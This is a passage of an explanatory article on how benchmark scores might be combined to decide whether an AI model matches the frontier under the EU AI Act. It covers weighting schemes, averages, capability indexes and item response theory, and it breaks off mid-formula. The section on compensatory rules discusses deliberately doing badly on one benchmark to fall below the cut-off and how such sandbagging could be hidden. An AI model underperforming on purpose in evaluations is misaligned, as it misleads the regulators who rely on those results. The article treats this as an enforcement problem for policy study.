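# Combining many benchmark scores into a finding that an AI model matches the frontier

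## The legal test and what it leaves open

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other firms' products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the usual example. Every provider, meaning the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, has some duties on documentation and copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because lawmakers linked the most serious dangers to the highest capabilities.

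The Act puts a model in the most capable class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. People in the field call those models the frontier, so *frontier parity* is a short name for the finding that a model matches or exceeds them.

Much of the evidence for such a finding comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions scored by the share of right answers, or programming jobs that automatic tests accept or reject. Models' scores can be compared because every model faces the same tasks under the same rule. Each benchmark covers only some kinds of work, so comparing general-purpose models requires many of them. The Act gives benchmarks a role in the finding but contains no method for turning many scores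 into one yes or no.

### What turns on the finding

The legal name of the upper class is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, training data and number of users.

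The European Commission explained how it reads these provisions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it has announced that it will follow this reading when it does.

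A provider whose model enters the class must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply continuously throughout the model's life. The Commission counts that life from the start of the large pre-training run, the main training run that gives a model its general abilities, and includes whatever the provider does to the model afterwards. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, but not if the model has systemic risk. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists systemic risks including cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, manipulation of people, damage to their fundamental rights and humans losing control of an AI system.

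The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to fine providers under the chapter since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In late August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties. The Commission has not publicly named the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

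### Compute does most of the sorting

In practice few models enter the class through a comparison of capabilities. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total over all training is the model's training compute. The threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to regard a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

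This kind of threshold is easy to administer because developers allocate compute before training begins and can tell in advance whether a model will cross it. They must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or they learn that it will, so a notification can arrive before the model exists.

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities when explaining its lower threshold, and Article 51(3) anticipates that better algorithms and more efficient hardware will make the thresholds out of date. A developer can use more than 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model, in which case it can contest the presumption under a procedure in the Act. A developer can also build a frontier model with less compute, in which case the Commission has the power to designate the model.

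A model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class as soon as it has them, whatever its compute. Yet on the Commission's reading, the duty to notify is triggered only by crossing 10^25 operations, or by crossing a separate compute threshold when modifying a model already in the class. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations and its model matches the frontier, the extra duties apply on the face of the text, but the developer has no duty to notify and no official yardstick for determining whether its model qualifies.

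### How a provider contests the presumption

Article 52(2) allows a provider to attach arguments to its notification. A provider could argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rules out the most obvious version of this argument by not accepting safeguards, present or planned, as a reason for leaving a model out of the class. Most providers who want their model left out will probably have to argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, which means arguing that it does not match the frontier.

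For this argument, the European Commission expects the provider to supply what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. Because notification can come before training ends, these results may be forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which project a model's performance from the trend across smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to send any other information that bears on capability, including the architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples, data handling, training techniques, input and output types, expected tool use and expected context length (how much material the model can take in at once).

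The provider bears the burden of producing this evidence. Its arguments must be sufficiently substantiated and must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. It considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold and other elements that influence capability, including achieved or forecast benchmark scores. A provider whose model was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore presumably starts from a worse position than one at 1.1 × 10^25 with identical scores, but the Commission has not indicated how much worse.

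It also has not set a capability level that would decide whether a model is in the class. It expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, so a score that puts a model in the class one year may not be enough later.

The timing favours the Commission. A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only on the day the provider learns of the decision. A provider facing rejection has a right to see a draft of the decision and the file, and to be heard, and the Commission must give reasons. If the Commission relied on benchmark scores, it would have to explain how they added up to frontier parity. Officials will need to be able to write down whatever method they use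 and defend it in court.

### Where a combined score can matter

A contested notification is the clearest occasion on which somebody has to combine scores, but the Act creates others.

| Occasion | Who acts | What the scores bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by capability, Article 51(1)(a) | Nobody needs to; the class applies of itself | Whether the model has high-impact capabilities, at any level of compute |
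| Contest of the presumption, Article 52(2) | The provider, with its notification | Whether a model above 10^25 falls short of the most advanced models all the same |
| Fresh notification after a successful contest | The provider, if the facts behind the decision change substantially | Whether the model has caught up since |
| Designation, Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | Whether capabilities or impact are equivalent, under Annex XIII |
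| Reassessment of a designation, Article 52(5) | The provider, six months after designation at the earliest | Whether objective, detailed and new reasons take the model out of the class |
| Delegated act, Article 51(3) | The Commission | Which benchmarks and thresholds apply to everyone from then on |

A delegated act is a legal instrument by which the Commission, using a power delegated by the legislature, supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. It could set the benchmarks, and perhaps the method of combining them, for all models at once, whereas in every other row of the table the Commission or a provider can argue about one model and its scores. The Commission has also left open the possibility that benchmarks might one day help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.

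### The position in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made 43 amendments to the AI Act in the summer of 2026. None of them changes Article 3(64)'s definition, Articles 51, 52 and 55, or Annex XIII. The only change within Chapter V concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The AI Act Service Desk's text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the presumption at 10^25 and marks no passage of Article 51 as amended.

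The Omnibus restates the terms of the Commission's power under Article 51(3). The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Either institution can revoke the power at any time. Either can also block a particular act within three months of receiving it, and can have that period extended by another three months. An act that the Commission sent them in December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

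No such act on benchmarks or thresholds is known, adopted or in draft, although a draft could have gone to public consultation unnoticed. The best indication of the Commission's plans is second-hand. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a report by MLex, a regulatory news service, on an internal Commission note from February. The year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold, but a measure on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models ranked first. The Commission had moved criteria for systemic risk down the list, and it was unclear whether they could still be adopted in 2026. If the note still reflects the Commission's plans, the 10^25 threshold may well change before anyone writes an official rule for combining scores.

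Research is under way. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an external study, Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), which does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

### Two models whose scores cross

An invented example shows why the missing method matters. Model R is the reference, whose scores set the level other models must reach, and Model C is the candidate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

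| Benchmark | Model R | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90 | 92 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 60 |
| Programming | 70 | 74 |
| Long office tasks | 50 | 46 |

C is slightly ahead of R on science and programming, slightly behind on office tasks and far behind on mathematics. If C were at least as good as R on all four, any rule under which a better score never counts against a model would put it level with R or above. Because C is ahead on some and behind on others, whether it matches R depends on choices that nobody has made in law.

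Start with a plain average over the four benchmarks and require C to reach R's average. R has 72.5 and C has 68, so C does not match the frontier. Now alter one thing at a time:

- Leave mathematics out. R's average falls to 70 and C's rises to 70.7, so C matches.
- Keep all four benchmarks and, instead of averaging, ask whether C reaches R's score on at least half of them. It does so on two of the four and matches.
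- Return to the average of all four and accept any model within five points of R. The line is now 67.5, and C matches with half a point to spare.

Each of these changes can be defended. Someone might leave out mathematics because few dangerous uses depend on it, count benchmarks instead of averaging scores because one very bad result can outweigh several good ones in an average, or allow a margin because scores vary between test runs. Someone who wanted the opposite result could defend the original set-up just as easily.

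Any method of combining scores has to settle these same matters. It needs a *basket*, the set of benchmarks that go into the comparison. It needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns a model's scores on the basket into one number or one yes-or-no answer. And it needs a *cut-off*, the value at or above which a model counts as matching the frontier. In symbols, a model with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ has frontier parity when

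$$f(s_1, \dots, s_n) \ge c,$$

where the basket determines which scores appear, $f$ is the aggregation rule and $c$ is the cut-off. The choices are not fully independent. When the rule changes from an average to a count, the cut-off changes from a number of points to a number of benchmarks, and somebody has to choose it again: had the example required three benchmarks out of four, C would have failed.

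The burden of proof could decide whether a model like C falls inside the class, so two models with identical scores could be classified differently. If training C took more than 10^25 operations, its developer would have to call the presumption manifestly into question, and two wins in four would hardly do that. If training took fewer, the Commission could designate C only if it concluded for itself that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, despite the 20-point gap in mathematics.

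The legal texts give more guidance on some of the three choices than on others. They give some on the basket. The tools must be "appropriate", and recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A basket made up only of programming tests would be hard to reconcile with that recital. But the Commission has not prescribed a list of benchmarks, so a provider contesting the presumption chooses which results to send, and the provider of C would naturally start with mathematics.

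The legal test provides almost no guidance on how to combine scores across capabilities. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" in the plural, which could mean that a model must match the frontier in each one, in most, or overall. The European Commission refers to a "level of capabilities" beyond which a model counts as one of the most advanced. This suggests a single scale, but the Commission never commits to one.

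Under "match or exceed", a model that equals the frontier meets the cut-off, but the definition does not specify how close counts as equal or which model to compare against. It refers to "the most advanced" models as though their identity were already known. When each leading model outscores the other on some benchmarks, as R and C do, identifying the most advanced one already requires a basket of benchmarks and a rule for combining the scores.

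## One weighted average of all the scores

The most direct way to turn many scores into one answer is to multiply each score by a weight, add the products and compare the total with a cut-off. A plain average gives every benchmark the same weight. Anyone who can run the benchmarks can calculate the total and check each step.

A weighted average has advantages in a legal test. If the Commission published the weights and the cut-off in advance, a provider could work out for itself where its model stood, and could use forecast scores to estimate this before training ended. Two providers with identical scores would get the same answer. The Commission could state most of the reasons it owes a rejected provider in one line. Averaging also reduces the effect of a bad test run. An error on one of ten benchmarks moves an equally weighted average by a tenth of that error, but could decide the outcome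 under a rule that examines each benchmark separately.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes many indexes that compare countries. In 2023 it defended them on similar grounds, arguing that readers can interpret one composite more easily than they can find a common trend in many separate indicators. It also conceded that users often misinterpret composites because they cannot see how the numbers were produced. Publishing the formula removes part of that difficulty, but readers can still easily misread the weights.

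### Weights taken from the data

Computing the weights is one way to avoid an argument over how to set them. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a method for this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre. The study presents their opinion, not the Commission's position, and they leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

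Their worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises. The example leaves out two other benchmarks in their recommended basket, on which a model uses tools to carry out longer software and machine-learning jobs.

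The method starts from a table that the regulator would keep, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It has four steps:

1. For each benchmark $i$, compute the mean $m_i$ of the scores in its column and their spread $s_i$, the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean.
2. Standardise every score $x_i$ by computing $z_i = (x_i - m_i)/s_i$. A model with $z_i = 1$ is one spread above the average on that benchmark, whatever units the benchmark uses.
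3. Find the first principal component (PC1). This is the set of numbers $v_i$, with squares adding up to 1, for which the sum $\sum_i v_i z_i$ varies most from model to model. If each model were a dot in a space with one axis per benchmark, PC1 would be the direction in which the cloud of dots is longest.
4. Give any new model the score $\sum_i v_i z_i$, using the means, spreads and $v_i$ from the table.

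Because the means, spreads and $v_i$ stay fixed until someone changes the table, the last step reduces to a weighted sum of raw scores plus a constant:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad w_i = \frac{v_i}{s_i}, \qquad b = -\sum_i \frac{m_i v_i}{s_i}.$$

With the four benchmarks, and scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, Hobbhahn and colleagues obtained

$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA-diamond} + 2.30\,\text{MATH-level-5} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25.$$

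The constant shifts the scale so that a model with the table's average result on all four benchmarks scores zero. Possible scores range from −5.25, for zeros on all four benchmarks, to 4.90, for perfect results on all four.

The study takes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an illustrative reference model. Its score comes out as follows.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o's result | Coefficient | Product |
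|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Sum of products | | | 6.23 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.98 |

The study's own table gives GPT-4o, the reference model, a score of 0.993, computed with unrounded coefficients. The illustrative cut-off of 0.99 comes from that score and has no other meaning. But under the printed formula, which uses rounded coefficients, GPT-4o falls about 0.016 short of the cut-off, which is equivalent to half a percentage point on GPQA-diamond. A regulator using this kind of formula would have to publish the exact coefficients or compute the cut-off with the rounded ones as well.

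It would also have to specify how providers run the tests, since a provider can only compute its own score reliably if everyone measures the same way. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose having models reason step by step without worked examples, and running MMLU-Pro once and the other three tests three times each. They suggest that the regulator could supply the code.

The argument for using PC1 rather than another set of weights is that it may capture what the law is meant to identify. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as "general capabilities". They take the technique from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who showed in 2024 that components extracted this way from benchmark results rise regularly with training compute. Whether models have one general capability is disputed. Either way, PC1 depends only on how scores vary together across models. A benchmark gets a large $v_i$ when models that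 do well on it also tend to do well on the others, regardless of how much the skill it tests matters to safety.

### What the weights mean

The study also gives each $v_i$ as a share of the total: 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 for GPQA-diamond, 0.251 for MATH-level-5 and 0.233 for HumanEval. From these nearly equal shares, Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the analysis does not treat any benchmark as much more informative than the rest. In the formula, however, a point on GPQA-diamond counts for two thirds more than a point on HumanEval.

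Both descriptions are correct because they refer to different units. The shares apply to standardised scores, and dividing each share by the benchmark's spread gives the coefficient for raw scores. The published figures imply a spread of about 15 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, 20 on MMLU-Pro, 22 on MATH-level-5 and a little over 23 on HumanEval. A gain of one spread counts about the same on every benchmark, but a gain of one percentage point counts most on GPQA-diamond, where models' scores are closest together.

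The spread in turn depends on which models are in the table, so HumanEval's weight partly reflects a few failed runs and not only a judgment about programming. Four of the study's 33 models scored below 25% on HumanEval, including DeepSeek-R1, which kept running out of room before it submitted an answer. These four account for about three quarters of the variance in HumanEval scores. Without them, the spread would shrink to about 10 points, and with the same $v_i$ the HumanEval coefficient would more than double.

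The coefficients determine how many points on one benchmark offset a point lost on another. Suppose a model scores ten points below GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond and equals it on the other three benchmarks. It can make up the loss with 12.6 extra points on MMLU-Pro or 14.2 on MATH-level-5. On HumanEval it would need 16.5 extra points, which is impossible because GPT-4o is only 9.8 points below a perfect score.

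The OECD and Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that the weights in a weighted sum set how much of one part makes up for a loss in another, although people who choose them usually think they are stating how important each part is. The handbook adds that weights are value judgments whichever method produces them, even a statistical one. Choosing PC1 means deciding that the parts of capability that vary together are the ones that should count.

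### The simplified version

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a weighted average if the authority wants the simplest reasonable approach. The authority first rescales each benchmark to run from 0 to 1. It then weights each benchmark either by its share of PC1, about 0.25 each in the example, or by how important it thinks the benchmark is, possibly with the help of experts. The weighted average also lies between 0 and 1, and the cut-off again comes from an existing model. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect this version to lose very little accuracy while being easier for a wide audience to follow.

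With four equal weights, GPT-4o's score is the average of its results, 0.638. This leaves the results as they are, since percentages of right answers already run from 0 to 1. But "rescale to run from 0 to 1" can also mean min-max scaling, which subtracts each benchmark's lowest result in the table and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest. GPT-4o then scores 0.73, and a point on GPQA-diamond again counts most, because the observed range is narrowest there. Either reading would work if the authority said which it was using and applied it to both the reference model and the candidates.

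When every benchmark gets equal weight, whoever chooses the benchmarks also decides how much each subject counts. With three programming benchmarks and one science benchmark, programming gets three quarters of the total weight. The OECD handbook describes the same effect in country indexes, along with double counting, where two indicators that measure nearly the same thing both get full weight. It cautions against cutting weights merely because two indicators correlate, since they may still measure different things that both matter.

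Experts can set the weights through a quick procedure that the handbook calls budget allocation. Each expert distributes 100 points over the indicators, and each indicator's average becomes its weight. This works for up to ten or twelve indicators. With more, the experts find it hard to stay consistent. The handbook recommends choosing experts on the whole subject, such as biodiversity specialists rather than ornithologists for a biodiversity index. For frontier parity, that would mean people who know about systemic risk from AI in general, rather than the makers of the individual benchmarks.

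Replacing equal weights with expert ones can change a ranking considerably. In the handbook's running example, an index of countries' technological achievement, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second when experts set the weights by comparing the indicators two at a time. The experts put more than a fifth of the total weight on each of two indicators on which Korea did well.

### Three ways to average

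Once the weights are set, there are still several ways to average the scores. With equal weights, the weighted sum is the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ scores. The mean of ranks is a model's average position when the models are ordered on each benchmark, so lower is better. The invented models R (90, 80, 70 and 50) and C (92, 60, 74 and 46) each lead on two of four benchmarks, and each model's average depends on the method.

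| Average | Model R | Model C | Does C match R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72.5 | 68.0 | No, but yes with a margin of five points |
| Geometric mean | 70.85 | 65.84 | No, and it misses a margin of five points by 0.01 |
| Mean of ranks | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

In an arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain counts the same at any level. A geometric mean gives equal weight to equal ratios, so moving from 10 to 20 counts as much as moving from 40 to 80. C's 60 in mathematics therefore lowers its average a little more than it does in the arithmetic mean. Compared with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean favors models with even results over models with one very low score.

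An older argument for the geometric mean comes from computer benchmarking, where engineers often report a machine's speed on each program relative to a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that taking the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them. For example, if Model A scores 40 and 10 on two benchmarks and Model B scores 20 and 20, A's scores are 2 and 0.5 times B's. Those ratios average 1.25, so A seems to be 25% ahead. But B's scores are 0.5 and 2 times A's, so B also seems to be 25% ahead. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

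The same mistake is easy to make with the AI Act's test, because it is natural to report a candidate's results as percentages of the reference model's. The arithmetic mean of such percentages is never lower than the geometric mean, so using it would favour finding that candidates match the frontier. The problem comes from dividing each benchmark score by the reference model's before averaging, so averaging the raw scores first and then comparing the averages avoids it.

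The geometric mean has its own weaknesses. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, and an old Llama 2 model in the study's table scored zero on three of the four benchmarks. The result also depends on where the scale starts. Guessing on a ten-option test scores about 10%, which one might reasonably subtract before averaging. Suppose one model scores 20 on such a test and 80 on another, and a second model scores 40 on both. Both have a geometric mean of 40, but if 10 is subtracted from each model's first score, the second model leads 34.6 to 28.3. The subtraction wouldn't change the gap between their arithmetic means, because it lowers both by the same amount.

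Ranks avoid both problems because they don't change under any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. But they also discard the size of every gap. C's 20-point deficit in mathematics counts as much as its two-point lead in science, so C ties with R.

Ranks also depend on which other models are compared. Adding a Model D that scores 70 in mathematics, between C and R, and comes last on the other three benchmarks would push C down to third place in mathematics, even though D is worse than R at everything. C's mean rank would become 1.75 against R's 1.5, so C would no longer match R, although neither model has changed. The OECD handbook gives a more drastic example with seven indicators and four countries. Counting points for each place, country *a* wins with 13, ahead of *b* with 12, *c* with 11 and *d* with 6. Removing *d*, which came last, reverses the order of the other three,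 with *c* on 8, *b* on 7 and *a* on 6. Under a rank rule, a provider's legal duties could change because another company released or withdrew a mediocre model.

How the order of the models responds to changes of scale and of field can be set side by side:

| Average | Multiplying one benchmark's scores by a constant | Adding a constant to one benchmark's scores | Another model joining the field |
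|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of raw scores | Can change the order | No effect | No effect |
| Geometric mean | No effect | Can change the order | No effect |
| Mean of ranks | No effect | No effect | Can change the order |
| PC1 score | No effect once recomputed | No effect once recomputed | Can change the order once recomputed |

When every benchmark reports the percentage of tasks done, the first column matters little, and few methods are as simple as the arithmetic mean. The mean becomes a problem when even one benchmark reports something else, such as dollars earned or a chess-style rating.

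### How far strengths may make up for weaknesses

Every average is a *compensatory* rule, because it allows a high score on one benchmark to make up for a low one on another. The OECD handbook illustrates this with two imaginary countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, though life in the two would be very different. The geometric mean is 2.14 for the first and 6 for the second. The handbook calls the geometric mean an in-between solution, since it still allows compensation but requires larger gains elsewhere to offset a drop in a score that is already low.

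The handbook presents the incentive this creates as an advantage. If the first country raises one of its 1s to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19%, while a one-point increase raises the second country's by only 4%, so governments have reason to work on their weak spots. AI providers near the cut-off have the opposite incentive, because a lower total can exempt them from the extra duties. If GPT-4o's result on GPQA-diamond fell from 43.9% to 10%, its arithmetic mean over the four benchmarks would drop by 13% and its geometric mean by 31%, so the geometric mean gives a larger reward for deliberately doing badly on one test.

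Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that a provider who wanted a low total would pick the benchmark that lowers it most. They count on damage to the provider's reputation to deter this, and they would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower results. If the authority got substantially better results using the methods the provider said it had used, the authority's results would take precedence. Hobbhahn and colleagues think deliberate failure would be easiest to hide in tests of longer jobs, where the set-up leaves more choices to the provider.

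Whether a high score in one area should make up for a low score in another depends on what frontier parity is for. A model that is weak in mathematics and superb at everything else is surely among the most advanced, and it would seem wrong to exclude it for one gap. In the handbook's example, however, an analyst holds that economic growth cannot make up for damage to the environment, so neither an arithmetic nor a geometric mean is suitable. The systemic risks behind the Act look more like the environmental example, since being poor at office work does not make a model less useful for cyberattacks. A specialist that equals the best models at hacking but trails them elsewhere would have a mediocre average, which would put it outside the class.

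A weighted sum also assumes that each capability contributes separately. The handbook's counterexample is acid pollution, where several gases together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, knowledge of chemistry and the ability to carry out long tasks unaided could be far more dangerous in one model than in two, and no choice of weights in a sum can capture that interaction. A benchmark that tests both at once would address this.

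### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes the best-known single score for them, the Intelligence Index. The company chooses the index's weights and describes the index in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the score.

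| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce files for business projects that span several weeks |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete workflows across simulated business software |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions from long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept |
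| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Do programming and system administration through typed commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carry out research workflows through typed commands |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve 40 difficult physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer factual questions without inventing answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 questions selected from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning |

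AA-Omniscience counts as two parts, with a weight of 10% for the share of right answers and 5% for avoiding false ones. Most of the other evaluations produce percentages that can go straight into the average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, like those used in chess, which Artificial Analysis derives from a checklist and from comparisons between different models' work. To put the rating on the same scale, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 to the index, as much as a gain of 7.5 percentage points on HLE-Diamond or 15 on GDP.pdf. The company also chose the 500 and the 2,000, which affect the influence of AA-Briefcase just as its weight does. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so later comparisons do not shift the index.

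A high score on one evaluation in the index can offset a low score on another, but some of the evaluations allow much less offsetting within a task. An answer on GDP.pdf earns credit only if it meets every criterion for the task. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a single safeguard gets nothing for that task, however much of it was done. On FrontierCode, a model gets nothing for a task if it fails one essential check. A regulator could similarly set strict conditions inside each benchmark and average the results.

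High scores in one category can offset low scores in another, even in ordinary cases. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who tracks the index, lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, for a total of 26.0. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total, so the total alone doesn't show that Mistral Large 4 scores about three times as high in knowledge work as in science.

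A provider cannot compute the index alone, so as a legal standard it lacks one of the main advantages of a weighted average. The AutomationBench-AA tasks and the list of CritPt problems are private, and the AA-Briefcase rating requires other models' work for comparison. Publishing the private material would let providers check more of their own results, but it would also make it easier to train a model on the test.

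Artificial Analysis says that its general index may not suit every use, and it also publishes indexes for single professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that the weights in these indexes follow how often each capability appears in the real work of the field. In the index for finance and accounting, AA-Briefcase counts for 30%, twice its share in the general index, and knowledge of business subjects counts for 25%. The published method for the general index does not tie its weights to systemic risk.

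## An ability estimated from the pattern of scores

A weighted average needs every model to have a score on every benchmark, and few tables of scores are complete. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the table. The gaps arise because developers choose which results to publish, independent testers run other tests, and both lose interest in a benchmark once the leading models get nearly all of it right. An authority that averaged whatever scores it had would favour models that happened to take easier tests.

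The alternative is to treat each score as evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly, much as examiners treat exam answers as evidence of what a student knows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, lists GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, at 78% on a set of mock mathematics competition problems and at 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Someone who saw only one of these scores would misjudge the model, but both can be consistent with the same ability once an analyst has estimated how hard each benchmark is.

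An ability estimate suits the legal test because the Commission has to compare a candidate with the most advanced models even if nobody has run them all on the same benchmarks. The Commission also expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise, and a scale that stays in use after individual benchmarks are replaced can record the rise. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre, reject plain averages of accuracy for related reasons. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the score a model can get by guessing, and an improvement of 10% means more when the baseline is 90% than when it is 30%.

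### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. It gives each student an ability $\theta$, and each question a difficulty $b$ and a slope $a$. The probability that the student answers correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. As ability rises above difficulty, the probability climbs towards 1 along an S-shaped curve, and the slope sets how steeply. The analyst starts with only the answers, and estimates the abilities $\theta$, difficulties $b$ and slopes $a$ that together make those answers most probable.

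An invented example, with benchmarks in place of questions, shows how this method connects models that never took the same test. Benchmarks E and H both have a slope of 0.2. Model X took only E, model Y took only H, and both scored 50%. Model Z took both and scored 88% on E and 12% on H. Under the formula, Z's ability is ten points above E's difficulty and ten points below H's, so H is 20 points harder than E. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so X's ability equals E's difficulty and Y's equals H's. Y's ability is therefore 20 points higher than X's, even though their scores were identical.

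The comparison depends on Z. Suppose Z's developer had trained it on E's questions, and it would have scored 73% without that training. Z would then be only five points above E, and the true gap between X and Y would be 15 points. One company's training choice would have changed how two other companies' models compare. Real data sets have many linking models, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

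The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would not change any prediction. Stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match would also leave the predictions unchanged. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to fix two points by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

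Epoch AI applies this idea in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and takes 14 from developers' own reports.

Epoch first rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores 0 and the highest achievable score is 1. On a four-option test, 62.5% becomes 0.5. In the older version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the easier tiers were faulty, so a model that got 57% on those tiers would now score 1.

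When a model has results from several settings, such as different amounts of thinking or different hosting companies, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark. This suits a test of what a model can do, but the best scores may come from different settings, so the ECI may not describe any single configuration of the model. Taking the maximum also favors models tested more often. If five settings were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the five would on average be 3.5 points above a single run.

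The statistical model is in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

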